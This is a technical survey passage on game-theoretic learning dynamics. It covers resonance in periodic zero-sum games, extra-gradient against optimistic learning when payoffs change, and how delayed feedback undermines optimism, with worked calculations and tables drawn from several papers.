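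The counterexample in Fiez and colleagues' proof has a period of 3π. In the notation used here, a(t) is 1 for a time π, −1 for π/2 and 1 again for 3π/2. From (1, 0), the players go half a circle forward, a quarter back and three quarters forward, which returns them to the start. They cover the quarter where x is negative and y is positive three times, and the rest of the circle once. Over a full circle, x and y each total zero, and each of the two extra passes adds −1 to the total of x and 1 to the total of y. The totals over one period are therefore −2 and 2, and dividing by 3π gives averages of about −0.21 for x and 0.21 for y.

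This failure occurs only if the players end each period exactly where they began it. If the last phase lasted 1.6π instead of 1.5π, the players would start each period 18 degrees further round than the one before. Over 20 periods the errors would point equally in all directions and cancel.

In other games, the players return to their starting strategies at the end of each period, however long it is. Fiez and colleagues also multiply the payoffs of Matching Pennies by a sine wave, so that the second half of each period undoes the first. Suppose the players use continuous-time multiplicative weights and one of them starts by playing heads with probability 0.7. If the period is 0.2, that player's average probability of heads never falls below 0.6.

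In a two-player game with a fixed equilibrium, Fiez and colleagues prove that each player's average payoff converges to the average value of the games in one period. In continuous time, multiplicative weights with two actions has total regret of at most log 2 ≈ 0.69. The equilibrium strategy guarantees each player at least the value of the game at every moment, so neither player's total payoff can fall more than 0.69 below the total value. After 1,000 units of time, the average payoff is therefore within 0.0007 of the average value. The proof fails if the equilibrium moves, because no single strategy then guarantees the value at every moment.

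### When the equilibrium moves in step with the players

*Synchronization in Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games Triggers Divergence from Nash Equilibrium* (Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe, 2024) studies periodic games with a moving equilibrium. It compares the players to a frictionless pendulum and the moving equilibrium to an outside force that shakes it. If the shaking matches the pendulum's own rhythm, the swings keep growing.

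Suppose the equilibrium goes round a small circle of radius c at speed ω, while the players turn about it at speed Ω. We can write the players' position as a complex number, z = x + iy. Multiplying by i is then a quarter turn, and e^{iωt} is the point at angle ωt on a circle of radius 1. Gradient descent-ascent becomes

z′ = iΩ·(z − c·e^{iωt}).

The bracket is the players' position relative to the equilibrium, and the factor i makes them move at right angles to it. One solution has the form z = B·e^{iωt}. Substituting it gives ω·B = Ω·B − Ω·c, so

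B = Ωc/(Ω − ω).

Players who start at the centre follow z = B·(e^{iωt} − e^{iΩt}), the difference between this motion and their own cycle.

In Matching Pennies, Ω is 2 when x and y measure how far each player's probability of heads is from 0.5. If c = 0.025 and ω = 3, then B = 0.05/(2 − 3) = −0.05. The players' distance from the centre is 0.1|sin(t/2)|, so it never exceeds 0.1 and returns to zero every 2π units of time.

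If ω = 2, the formula divides by zero, and the solution is z = −iΩc·t·e^{iΩt} instead. The distance from the centre is Ωct = 0.05·t, which reaches 0.5, the edge of the range of probabilities, at t = 10, after about three turns.

| Speed of the game, ω | Size of the response, B |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.026 |
| 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | grows by 0.05 per unit of time |
| 3 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.003 |

If the payoffs change slowly, the players' strategies keep circling the equilibrium as it moves. If the payoffs change very fast, the effects of the changes nearly cancel out before the strategies have moved far.

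Average strategies do not converge at ω = 2 either. They keep circling the centre at a distance of about c, because each turn is wider than the last and so earlier turns never fully cancel the latest one.

Fujimoto and colleagues add 0.1·cos ωt to one payoff of Matching Pennies and subtract it from another. This moves the equilibrium back and forth along a line, with both equilibrium probabilities varying by up to 0.025 either side of 0.5. The motion is the sum of two circular motions in opposite directions, each half as large, and only the one that turns the same way as the players' strategies resonates with them. At ω = 2 the strategies move away from the centre at about 0.035 per unit of time.

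### The general theorem

Fujimoto and colleagues extend the result to every two-action zero-sum game whose payoffs vary smoothly and periodically. The players' cycling speed may also vary, so Ω now stands for its average. The average strategies generally diverge if Ω/ω is a whole number, and converge otherwise.

Over one period of such a game, the players' position turns through a fixed angle and shifts by a fixed amount. If the angle is not a whole number of turns, the two combine into a rotation about some other point, and play circles that point forever. If it is, the turn has no net effect, and the players move the same distance in the same direction every period. In the example with ω = 2, that distance is 0.157.

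A playground swing works the same way. Pushing it on every second swing still builds up its motion (Ω/ω = 2). If it gets two equal pushes in the same direction during each swing, half a cycle apart, the pushes cancel (Ω/ω = 1/2).

When the speed varies, the players spend longer on one side of their circle, as in Fiez and colleagues' counterexample. If the circle also grows, the error in the average grows with it, so the average diverges instead of circling. The average stays bounded if the speed is constant. If the equilibrium is fixed, the shift is zero and the circle doesn't grow.

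Convergence doesn't mean that the average is right. Fujimoto and colleagues note that the limit can differ from the equilibrium of the averaged game.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The theorem covers continuous-time gradient descent-ascent with two actions, smooth payoffs and unconstrained strategies. Fujimoto and colleagues tested the last three conditions in simulations, but not the learning rule or continuous time.

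The players have two cycling speeds in the three-action game and five in the six-action game. Play diverged whenever any of these speeds was a whole multiple of ω. Payoffs that jumped or had sharp corners gave similar results, but with more divergence at large multiples, probably because such waves contain many faster frequencies. In a ring of three players, resonance occurred when ω was √3 times the two-player speed, because the interaction among the three speeds up their cycle by that factor. Some resonances were so weak that, in a two-action test lasting 30,000 time units, the average strategies seemed to converge when Ω was three or more times ω.

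Keeping probabilities between 0 and 1 changes the result most. Near resonance, the strategies still swing widely, but the average converges even when Ω/ω is a whole number. For ordinary matrix games, the simulations therefore support the warning about large swings but not the one about diverging averages.

How fast the players cycle depends on their step size. With η = 0.01, players in the one-number game turn by about 0.01 radians per round, so a game that repeats every 628 rounds is in step with them. Doubling the step size would keep them in step, because they would complete two full cycles each time the game repeats. A step size of 0.015 would avoid this, because they would complete one and a half. Fujimoto and colleagues leave open whether optimistic learning and extra-gradient also resonate with a moving equilibrium.

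How fast players cycle can also depend on how far they are from equilibrium. *Seasonal Forcing in Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Dynamics* (Sorin, Zaks and Nepomnyashchy, 2026) describes three competing species, each of which outcompetes one of the others. In the balanced version without seasons, the population shares follow closed curves along which their product stays constant. A cycle takes about 10.9 units of time near the equilibrium, but this time grows without limit as the curves approach the edge, where one species nearly dies out. Seasonal forcing timed to match small cycles would therefore fall out of step with the cycles as they grew.

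Seasons can make populations much harder to predict. Sorin and colleagues switch the parameters of their models between two seasons and find cycles that last several years, as well as chaos, which is impossible in their three-species model with constant parameters. Ruelas, Rand and Rand earlier studied resonance in a rock-paper-scissors game with periodic payoffs in *Parametric Excitation and Evolutionary Dynamics* (2013).

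### Payoffs that respond to play

Recurrence can survive without a fixed period if the payoffs change in response to the players. Mai, Panageas and colleagues (2017), in *Rock-Paper-Scissors, Differential Games and Biological Diversity*, model several species whose payoffs depend on the environment. Species i has a population share x_i and an environmental weight w_i, and both sets of numbers add up to 1. Against species j, it receives its usual rock-paper-scissors payoff plus μ·(w_i − w_j), where μ sets the strength of the environment's effect. The weights follow

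w_i′ = w_i·(Σ w_j·x_j − x_i),

so a species with a small share gains weight, and its payoffs improve. This represents common species using up the resources that they depend on.

The imbalance of the populations is the sum of log(1/x_i), where x_i is the share of species i, and the imbalance of the environment is the sum of log(1/w_i), where w_i are its weights. Both can change, but the first plus μ times the second stays constant. Suppose three species start with shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and equal weights. The environment's imbalance then starts at its minimum, so the populations' imbalance can never rise above its starting value. This means the product of the three shares never falls below 1/32, and no species drops below 19% of the population. Since the motion also preserves volume, Poincaré's recurrence theorem applies.

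Skoulakis and colleagues extended this result using their larger fixed game, which includes the environment as a player. That game must be zero-sum after each player's payoffs are multiplied by a positive constant, and it must have an equilibrium that uses every action. The conserved quantity is then a weighted sum of all the players' distances from that equilibrium, including the environment's. The strategies' distance from the equilibrium of the current payoffs is not conserved.

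If the larger game has a unique equilibrium, average strategies and average payoffs converge to the equilibrium strategies and payoffs, unlike in Fiez and colleagues' periodic games. The usual argument for averages applies because the larger game is fixed.

Recurrence can be very slow, however. Skoulakis and colleagues simulated a game with 64 players and displayed their strategies as the colours of a picture. A rough version of the original picture reappeared within several hundred steps, but a clearer version took more than 100,000. The upper bound that Skoulakis and colleagues give for the expected recurrence time grows exponentially with the number of players.

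## Whether strategies settle: extra-gradient against optimism

Plain learning rules circle the equilibrium of a zero-sum game in continuous time and drift away from it in discrete rounds. If the payoffs stay fixed, optimistic learning and extra-gradient both correct this by giving last-iterate convergence, which means that the strategies themselves approach equilibrium, not only their averages. In a periodic game, one method can converge while the other diverges, even if the equilibrium never moves.

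### Two corrections for the same drift

Galina Korpelevich proposed extra-gradient in 1976. In each round the players take a trial step,

x̃ = x_t − η·A_t·y_t and ỹ = y_t + η·A_tᵀ·x_t,

then go back to where they started and take the real step, using the rewards that the same matrix gives at the trial point:

x_{t+1} = x_t − η·A_t·ỹ and y_{t+1} = y_t + η·A_tᵀ·x̃.

In the one-number form of Matching Pennies with η = 0.1, extra-gradient players at (1, 0) first try (1, 0.1) and then move from (1, 0) to (0.99, 0.1). Their distance from equilibrium falls from 1 to 0.995. Plain gradient play would have moved them to (1, 0.1), at a distance of 1.005.

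Optimistic learning is almost the same as extra-gradient, except that it takes its trial step with the previous round's rewards instead of the current round's. An optimistic player's strategy consists of a base point, which is η times its total past rewards, and a trial step, which is η times the last reward vector. The player then uses the rewards from the trial point to update the base point.

In a fixed game this difference hardly matters. Ota and Fujimoto (2025), in *The Hamiltonian of Poly-matrix Zero-sum Games*, add a friction term to continuous-time follow-the-regularized-leader and prove that play then converges to equilibrium. Optimism and extra-gradient both reduce to this rule in the limit of weak friction. In the one-number game, friction of strength α makes the distance to equilibrium shrink like e^(−αt). Both methods add friction of strength η, but the outward drift from discrete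 steps cancels half of it.

According to *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026), extra-gradient and optimistic methods remain standard examples of last-iterate convergence in zero-sum games, although the best possible rate is still not fully understood.

### Periodic games with a shared equilibrium

Feng and colleagues (2023) study periodic games in which the x-player's loss is x·A_t·y and the strategies are unconstrained. They prove that extra-gradient converges to a shared equilibrium at an exponential rate if the step size is below 1/σ, where σ is the largest factor by which any of the matrices A_t can lengthen a vector.

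The analysis uses Floquet's theorem, which turns a periodic rule into a fixed one. If each round's update multiplies the strategies by a matrix, then every full period multiplies them by the same product of those matrices. Play approaches zero from every starting point exactly when all the eigenvalues of this product have absolute value below 1. The eigenvalues of the separate rounds' matrices do not determine whether play converges. For example, optimism with η = 0.1 converges in Matching Pennies and in Matching Pennies with all its signs reversed, but it diverges when the two games alternate.

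Extra-gradient avoids this problem because no update takes the players further from a shared equilibrium, and each one brings them closer unless they are already at an equilibrium of that round's game. The distance therefore falls over a full period unless they are at an equilibrium of every game in it.

To show that the other methods can fail, Feng and colleagues use a game in which the x-player chooses one number and the y-player chooses two. The x-player pays x·(y₁ − y₂) in odd rounds and receives the same amount in even rounds. Optimism diverges exponentially at every step size. With η = 0.1, their formula gives a growth factor of 1.061 every two rounds, so the distance grows about 19-fold in 100 rounds. Extra-gradient with the same step size reduces the distance to 0.37 of its initial value.

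They also prove that negative momentum diverges in the example for every step size and every momentum fraction, although it converges in fixed games. In this method, each player subtracts a fraction of its last movement, and the y-player responds to the x-player's new strategy. With a setting that works in fixed games, where only the x-player subtracts and the fraction is one half, the distance grows by a factor of about 1 + 4η² every two rounds, compared with 1 + 6η² for optimism.

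Some starting points do converge under optimism or negative momentum. They form a set so thin that a randomly chosen start would miss it.

A smaller step size slows the divergence without preventing it. Feng and colleagues also simulate a game that repeats every three rounds, with entries between 1 and 7. The theorem covers extra-gradient with step sizes up to 0.11 in this game. Optimism diverges even at 0.01, while extra-gradient converges.

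### Why optimism diverges

A calculation in the one-number sign-flipping game, shorter than the published proofs, shows where the difference comes from. Write the players' strategies as one complex number, z = x + iy. With a_t = +1 in odd rounds and −1 in even ones, a plain gradient step multiplies z by 1 + iη·a_t. Two rounds multiply it by

(1 + iη)(1 − iη) = 1 + η².

Now add a trial step. Let a be the sign of the current payoffs and b the sign that the players assume when they take the trial step. The trial point is z + iηb·z, and the real step moves the players from z by iηa times the trial point. The result is

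z·(1 + iηa − η²·ab).

The last term moves the players towards equilibrium if a and b have the same sign, and away from it if they don't. Extra-gradient uses the current matrix, so the signs always match. Two rounds multiply the distance to equilibrium by (1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴.

Optimism assumes the previous round's sign, which is wrong in every round of this game. Two rounds therefore multiply the distance by about (1 + η²)² + η², or roughly 1 + 3η². This is approximate because an optimistic trial step also uses the previous round's strategies. The exact factor λ satisfies

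λ + η²/λ = 1 + 4η².

At λ = 1 the left side is only 1 + η², so one solution is above 1 for every step size. For η = 0.1, that solution is 1.0303. Feng and colleagues' formula for their own example gives the same factor once adjusted for that example's payoffs, which are in effect √2 times as large.

Play converges again if an optimistic player predicts from two rounds ago, the last round with the same sign, so the trial step itself does not cause the failure. The two-round factor is then about 1 − η². The player needs to know how often the game repeats, but not the payoff matrix. The table gives the results for η = 0.1.

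| Rule | Fixed game: factor per two rounds | Fixed game: distance after 1,000 rounds, from 1 | Sign-flipping game: factor per two rounds | Sign-flipping game: distance after 1,000 rounds, from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.01 | 145 | 1.01 | 145 |
| Optimism, predicting from the last round | 0.9899 | 0.006 | 1.0303 | 3 million |
| Optimism, predicting from the last round with the same sign | 0.9899 | 0.006 | 0.9899 | 0.006 |
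| Extra-gradient | 0.9901 | 0.007 | 0.9901 | 0.007 |

Existing theory mostly leaves out knowledge of this kind. *Prediction-Aware Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) criticizes the standard framework for time-varying games for this omission, and studies how the quality of players' predictions affects their welfare and convergence to equilibrium.

### How often the sign can flip

Optimism can still converge when some of its predictions are wrong. For small step sizes, a round in which it predicts the right sign lowers the logarithm of the distance by η²/2, and a round in which it predicts the wrong sign raises it by 3η²/2. One wrong prediction therefore cancels three right ones. If the payoffs flip every k rounds, one prediction in every k is wrong, so the two effects cancel at k = 4.

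| Rounds between flips | Approximate distance after 1,000 rounds, from 1, with η = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 150 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.05 |

If the payoffs rise and fall smoothly instead, advancing by an angle ω each round, the growth per round is proportional to 1/2 − cos ω. The same factor determines an optimistic player's regret when its losses oscillate, so the break-even cycle is six rounds in both cases. Optimism therefore risks divergence mainly when payoffs change a lot within a few rounds, which is also when the payoff variation V_T is large.

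### Multiplicative weights and probabilities

The unconstrained result leaves open what happens in ordinary Matching Pennies, where strategies are probabilities and cannot grow without bound. Feng and colleagues (2024) answer this for multiplicative weights, using their variant of the sign-flipping game with payoffs half as large.

They measure distance from equilibrium by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero at equilibrium and infinite when a player gives up an action that the equilibrium uses. If the players in Matching Pennies play heads with probabilities p and q, the divergence is

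−½·log(16·p·(1 − p)·q·(1 − q)).

For (0.6, 0.7) this is 0.108. In continuous time, multiplicative weights conserves the product inside the logarithm. Extra-gradient raises this product to its maximum, 1/16, and optimism drives it to zero.

The proof for optimism, which requires a small enough step size, has three parts:

1. Close to equilibrium, multiplicative weights behaves almost like gradient play. The two-round factor is exactly that of the one-number game with half the step size, about 1 + 3η²/4, so starting points arbitrarily close to equilibrium can lead away from it.
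2. Further out, the divergence grows by at least a constant times η³ every two rounds, until one player's strategy is within about √η of the edge.
3. Near the edge, play moves towards the edge and stays there.

Unless the players start exactly at equilibrium, the divergence therefore goes to infinity. If the x-player always plays tails, the y-player's rewards reverse exactly from one round to the next, so the y-player's strategy alternates between two values forever. Feng and colleagues find a continuous curve of such patterns, none of which is an equilibrium. With payoffs of 1 and −1, the duality gap in these patterns is at least 1 in every round, although it would be zero if both players played uniformly.

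Extra-gradient multiplicative weights converges in every periodic game whose matrices share a single equilibrium that uses every action, provided η times the size of the largest matrix is below 1. The divergence from that equilibrium falls over every period unless the players are already at it. This theorem gives no convergence rate, unlike the unconstrained one.

Simulations of two games with three actions per player agree with the theory. One game alternates between two matrices, and the other runs through four, beginning with rock-paper-scissors and its reverse. The strategies settle in both games under extra-gradient. Under optimism they move to the edge, and in the second game the probability of the third action falls to zero.

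### The second reading

Extra-gradient requires more feedback than ordinary repeated play provides. Each player sees one reward vector per round, but the real step requires a second one from the same matrix, at strategies that nobody has yet played in that round. Neither player can compute this second vector alone, because it depends on the matrix and on the opponent's trial strategy. For example, service providers competing for users cannot rerun yesterday's market at slightly different prices.

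Suppose players in the sign-flipping game try to avoid needing a second reading in each round by using odd rounds for trial steps and even rounds for real ones. The payoffs in the trial step then always have the opposite sign to those in the real step. Each pair of rounds multiplies the distance from equilibrium by about 1 + 3η²/2, so with η = 0.1 it grows about 1,700-fold in 1,000 rounds. Extra-gradient with only one reading per round therefore diverges in this game too.

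The comparison is fairer if each matrix lasts two rounds, so that both methods get feedback from it twice. Extra-gradient then takes one complete step per matrix and reduces the distance to 0.08 of its initial value in 1,000 rounds. Optimism increases it about 150-fold, because its prediction is still wrong every second round. Extra-gradient's advantage therefore does not come only from having more data. But its players must know when the matrix changes. If they start one round late, each trial step and its real step use different matrices, and play diverges as before.

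The objection is weaker when one program computes both players' strategies, as in training generative adversarial networks, because the program can evaluate the same matrix twice, which roughly doubles the computation. For independent players, the results show how much information about the current game helps, but not how to get it.

### Without a shared equilibrium

In the unconstrained results, all rounds share an equilibrium, because (0, 0) is an equilibrium of x·A·y for every matrix A. When strategies are probabilities, or payoffs have extra terms, the equilibrium can move from round to round. Extra-gradient then moves the players towards a different point each time, and there is no single point that they approach in every round.

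In the one-number game, suppose the x-player's loss is (x − c_t)·y, where c_t alternates between 0.1 and −0.1. The equilibrium then jumps between (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0). With η = 0.1, extra-gradient settles into a two-round cycle about 0.005 from the midpoint of the two equilibria. The strategies almost stop moving, but they are still about 0.1 from equilibrium in every round.

The outcome is worse if the payoffs change sign whenever the equilibrium moves, so that the x-player pays a_t·(x − c_t)·y. The c_t terms from the two rounds then push the y-player in the same direction, and y falls by 0.02 every two rounds. Extra-gradient's pull toward equilibrium grows with distance and balances this push only when y reaches about −2. The players end up twenty times as far from each equilibrium as the equilibria are from their midpoint, and halving the step size would double that distance. This resembles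 the resonance that occurs when an equilibrium moves in step with the players, except that extra-gradient's pull eventually stops the growth.

Feng and colleagues see a similar pattern when strategies are probabilities. They simulate a game whose payoffs repeat every three rounds. Two of the three payoff matrices have uniform play as their equilibrium, and the third does not. Extra-gradient settles into a cycle of three strategies, none of them an equilibrium, while optimism again moves to the edge of the strategy space. They report the same behaviour in other games but have no proof, since the usual techniques assume that play approaches a single point.

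*Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback* (2024) calls last-iterate convergence meaningless when the equilibrium keeps moving and measures the average gap instead.

### Payoffs that settle

If A_t = A + B_t and the disturbance B_t shrinks to zero, the payoffs approach those of a single game, A. Feng and colleagues show in the 2023 paper that optimism, extra-gradient and negative momentum all converge to the equilibria of A if the total size of the disturbances is finite and the step size is small enough. Disturbances of size 1/t^1.1 have a finite total, but disturbances of size 1/t do not.

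A simple example shows why the total matters. A number multiplied by 1 + 1/t in each round t grows 10,001-fold in 10,000 rounds, whereas one multiplied by 1 + 1/t² never grows more than 3.7-fold.

The bound on the speed of convergence is the larger of an exponentially shrinking term and the total disturbance still to come after round t/2. The bound can be very weak when the disturbances shrink slowly. For disturbances of size 1/t^1.1, the remaining total is about 4.3 at t = 10,000 and does not fall to 1 until round 20 billion. For disturbances of size 1/t⁴, it is below 0.000003 by round 100. Play converged faster than the bound in the experiments, and Feng and colleagues conjecture that a better bound exists.

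*Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback* gives a last-iterate convergence rate for the wider class of monotone games whose payoffs settle over time, when players see only the payoffs they receive. It describes this rate as the first for that class, although Feng and colleagues had already given one for the unconstrained matrix games within it.

Extra-gradient converges to the equilibria of the limiting game under the much weaker condition that B_t shrinks to zero, however slowly. Once the disturbances are small, no update can increase the size of the strategies. If the players kept returning to points well away from equilibrium, each return would reduce that size by at least a fixed amount, which cannot happen infinitely often. In simulations, extra-gradient converges even when the disturbances shrink as slowly as 1/(log t)^1.3.

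If the limiting matrix is invertible, the other two methods also converge as long as the disturbances vanish, because the limiting game then pulls the players in every direction. The methods can differ when the limiting game has no pull in some direction. In an example from Feng and colleagues, the limiting payment is x₁·y₁, which depends only on each player's first number. Even rounds add a disturbance b·x₁·y₂, where b = 8/t^0.1, which is still 3.2 after 10,000 rounds. In the simulation, with a step size of 0.015, extra-gradient converges, while optimism and negative momentum diverge.

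A rough calculation suggests that the divergence of optimism in this example is permanent. In the direction that the two rounds' payoffs cancel out, optimism multiplies the distance every two rounds by about

1 + 3η²·b²/(4 + b²).

That is a 13-fold increase in the first 10,000 rounds, and the growth never stops, because the sum of b² over all rounds is infinite. If b shrank faster than 1/√t, the sum would be finite and growth under optimism would stay bounded, even for some disturbances whose total size is infinite. Feng and colleagues leave open whether optimism and negative momentum require disturbances of finite total size in general.

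## Delayed feedback when the payoffs stay fixed

Optimism fails in the sign-flipping game because its predictions come from a round with different payoffs. Late feedback can also make these predictions inaccurate, even if the payoff matrix never changes. Fujimoto and colleagues give the example of competing firms that choose how much to produce and observe their sales only some time later. All the firms have to keep choosing while they wait.

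### What a player misses while it waits

Suppose that feedback arrives m rounds late. When the x-player chooses its strategy for round t+1, the latest reward vector it has seen comes from round t−m instead of round t. In a fixed game, its feedback gap is

u_{t+1} − u_{t−m} = −A·(y_{t+1} − y_{t−m}).

The opponent has now moved m+1 times since the last feedback instead of once.

In the one-number form of Matching Pennies, players at distance 1 from equilibrium rotate around it by about η radians per round, and their two rewards form a vector of length 1. With η = 0.1 and no delay, the latest reward vector they have seen differs from the next one by 0.1. With a delay of ten rounds, they rotate by 1.1 radians between the two, and the difference grows to 1.05, which is more than the length of the vector. With the same delay and η = 0.01, the difference is only 0.11.

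Smaller steps reduce this gap, though they would not reduce one caused by changing payoffs. They also slow learning, so a longer delay makes learning slower.

### The benchmark for a single learner

Kent Quanrud and Daniel Khashabi worked out in 2015 how much delayed feedback increases a single learner's regret. If d_t is the delay of round t's feedback and d_tot is the sum of all the delays, the best possible regret against arbitrary losses is of order √(T + d_tot). For 10,000 rounds with a delay of ten each, √(T + d_tot) is √110,000 ≈ 332, compared with 100 when there is no delay.

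Gradient descent achieves this order if it applies each reward vector when it arrives. Without delays, its regret is of order 1/η + η·T. Each missing vector leaves the learner about η away from where it would be with prompt feedback, which adds a term η·d_tot. The best step size is then 1/√(T + d_tot).

A variation on the coin-flip game shows why no learner can do better. A coin decides which of two rows wins 1 and which loses 1, but it is flipped only once every 11 rounds. With a delay of ten, the learner sees no results from a block of 11 rounds until the block is over, so its average payoff is 0. The better fixed row wins about 265 over 10,000 rounds, compared with about 80 when the coin is flipped every round. The ratio is 3.3, the same as 332 to 100.

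### Games that absorb delays

Early work on delays in games looked for conditions under which play still converges. In 2017, Zhou, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, in *Countering Feedback Delays in Multi-Agent Learning*, studied mirror descent in games that satisfy a condition called variational stability. Let v_i(z) be player i's payoff gradient when the players' strategies are z, and let z* be the equilibrium. The condition requires positive weights λ_i such that

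Σ λ_i·v_i(z)·(z_i − z*_i) < 0

at every z other than z*. The gradients, taken together, then always pull the players towards equilibrium. Strictly monotone games satisfy this with all the weights equal to 1.

Play converges to the equilibrium if all players experience the same delays, the delays are bounded, and the step sizes η_t have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. These steps shrink to zero, so the players move less and less during a delay, and eventually the pull toward the equilibrium outweighs the error from outdated feedback. With η_t = 1/t and a delay of ten rounds, the steps taken between rounds 990 and 1,000 add up to about 0.01.

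Zhou and colleagues also modified the algorithm so that players can have different delays that grow without limit. A player that receives nothing in a round reuses the last batch of gradients it received. The delay of round t's feedback may grow as fast as t·log t, which is about 6,900 rounds for feedback from round 1,000. But the guarantee for such long delays uses step sizes of 1/(t·log t·log log t). Their sum is infinite but reaches only about 3 after 10¹⁰⁰ rounds, so convergence could take far longer than any real game lasts. If the delays are bounded, step sizes of 1/t are enough.

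Héliou and colleagues extended this line of work in 2020 to players who see only their own payoffs. In their method, as Bistritz, Zhou and colleagues describe it in *No Weighted-Regret Learning in Adversarial Bandits with Delays* (2021), players put incoming payoffs in a queue and use one per round, however many arrive. If delays grow like t^a for some a below 1, the regret against an adversary is of order T^(3/4) + T^((2+a)/3). Delays that grow no faster than t^(1/4) therefore don't change the order of the regret. Since the bound depends only on how fast the longest delays grow, a few very late payoffs raise it as much as many would.

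Bistritz and colleagues consider delays so long that no algorithm can have low regret. If the feedback from round t takes another t·log t rounds to arrive, then after 10,000 rounds a player has seen the results of only about the first 1,230. They prove that in a two-player zero-sum game the average strategies can still approach equilibrium if the average gives early rounds more weight. With a weight of 1/t on round t, for example, those 1,230 rounds carry 79% of the total weight, and the share carried by rounds whose feedback has arrived tends to 100% as the game goes on. In general games, the weighted distribution of joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

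Matching Pennies does not satisfy the stability condition. When each player's strategy is written as a single number, x or y, the gradients are −y and x, so the weighted sum is (λ₂ − λ₁)·x·y, which cannot be negative everywhere. *Asynchronous Gradient Play in Zero-Sum Multi-Agent Games* adds a bonus for randomness to each player's payoff, which creates a pull toward equilibrium. Optimistic multiplicative weights then converges exponentially fast to a quantal response equilibrium, a solution concept for players who respond to payoffs imperfectly. Convergence is still exponential when delays are random, but it is slower because the algorithm must take smaller steps. Fujimoto and colleagues list a 2022 paper by Hsieh and colleagues as another early study of delays among several learners.

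### How one late round undoes optimism

Without delays, optimistic learning converges in Matching Pennies without a bonus. Fujimoto and colleagues proved in 2025 that a one-round delay is enough to prevent this.

They consider a version of follow-the-regularized-leader in which the prediction has an adjustable weight n:

x_{t+1} = the x that maximises η·x·(u_1 + … + u_{t−m} + n·u_{t−m}) − h(x).

The plain rule has n = 0 and standard optimism has n = 1. In the one-number game, with z = x + iy as before, the update becomes

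z_{t+1} = z_t + iη·z_{t−m} + iηn·(z_{t−m} − z_{t−m−1}).

If η is small, the players turn by about η radians per round, so their position k rounds ago was approximately (1 − ikη)·z_t. Substituting this for both past positions gives

z_{t+1} ≈ z_t·(1 + iη + (m − n)·η²).

The number in brackets has length 1 + (m − n)·η² + η²/2, to the same accuracy. Each round therefore multiplies the distance from equilibrium by about

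1 + (m − n + 1/2)·η².

The m comes from the delay. A reward vector that describes the current position pushes the players at a right angle to it. One that is m rounds old is at a right angle to where they were then, so part of the push points outwards. The −n comes from the prediction, which corrects the push for how fast the rewards are turning. The 1/2 is the outward drift that discrete steps cause even without any delay. (Fujimoto and colleagues use probability vectors, for which the effective step size is 2η.)

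The table shows the distance after 10,000 rounds with η = 0.01, for players who start at distance 1.

| Delay m | Plain rule, n = 0 | Standard optimism, n = 1 | Weight n = m + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.65 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 1.65 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 12 | 4.5 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 27,000 | 11,000 | 0.64 |

With a one-round delay, optimistic players drift outwards exactly as fast as plain players without a delay. Standard optimism diverges for any delay of one round or more.

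Its regret advantage disappears as well. The players' total regret depends on the sums of their strategies, which roughly equal the change in position divided by η. If the distance from equilibrium shrinks, the change in position is bounded and η can stay fixed, so total regret stays bounded. If the distance grows, a fixed η makes the change in position grow exponentially. To keep it bounded, players must reduce η to about 1/√T, which makes total regret of order √T, the same as against an arbitrary opponent.

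The proof covers strategies without limits, but the same thing happened in Fujimoto and colleagues' experiments with probabilities.

### Putting more weight on the prediction

The formula also suggests that choosing n larger than m + 1/2 would remedy the problem. The smallest whole number that works is m + 1. Ideally, a player would choose its strategy for round t+1 using the total reward of every action up to and including that round, but the last m + 1 reward vectors are missing. A weight of m + 1 replaces each missing vector with the latest one that has arrived.

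These replacements are 1, 2, …, m + 1 rounds out of date, which adds up to

λ = (m + 1)(m + 2)/2.

For a delay of ten rounds, λ is 66. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the RVU inequality, which limits an optimistic player's regret by its prediction errors minus its movement, still holds under delay if the prediction errors are multiplied by λ². To keep the movement terms large enough to offset these larger errors, the players must divide their step size by λ, and the regret bound becomes λ times larger. In the earlier two-action example, total regret was at most 3 without delay, so the bound becomes 3λ, which is 9 for a delay of one round and 198 for a delay of ten. The bound does not depend on the number of rounds, but it grows with the square of the delay.

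This bound on total regret also holds in general-sum games, where each player's own regret is of order m^(3/2)·T^(1/4). In zero-sum games, including networks of players who each play zero-sum games against their neighbours, the strategies converge to an equilibrium if the step size is small enough. The convergence theorem requires a regularizer that keeps strategies away from the boundary of the strategy space, such as the one that gives multiplicative weights, and it gives no convergence rate.

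The experiments agree closely with the formula. In Matching Pennies with a delay of ten rounds, η = 0.01 and 100,000 rounds, total regret was large and kept oscillating for weights of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, but settled at a small value for weights of 11, 13 and 15. Results were similar in a variant of rock-paper-scissors that is not zero-sum because ties also give a small payoff.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested convergence in a zero-sum rock-paper-scissors game with unequal payoffs, a delay of four rounds and η = 0.1. Multiplicative weights diverged with a weight of 3 or 4, faster with 3, and converged with a weight of 5 or 6, faster with 6. This order matches the formula, which gives growth proportional to 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 for weights of 3, 4, 5 and 6, although its derivation assumes a different game and a different regularizer.

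Regret was still large in one region where the weight exceeded the delay, for example with a delay of 30 and a weight of 35. Fujimoto and colleagues attribute this to a step size that is too large for such a long delay. The exact version of the update confirms this, since play in the one-number game with these values converges only if η is below about 0.016, and an η of 0.01 with probability vectors corresponds to 0.02 in that game.

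Real delays often vary. If a player knows the longest possible delay, it can wait that long before using each round's feedback, so that every delay is effectively the same. This is simple but wasteful if long delays are rare.

### Predicting further ahead

In the rock-paper-scissors experiment, a weight of 6 worked better than the 5 needed to make up for the delay. Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu (2026) explain why in *Linear Convergence in Games with Delayed Feedback via Extra Prediction*. Their n counts only the weight beyond m, so in the notation used here their "next-step prediction" (n = 1) is a weight of m + 1 and their "extra prediction" (n = m/2 + 1) is a weight of 3m/2 + 1. For a delay of ten rounds, these weights are 11 and 16.

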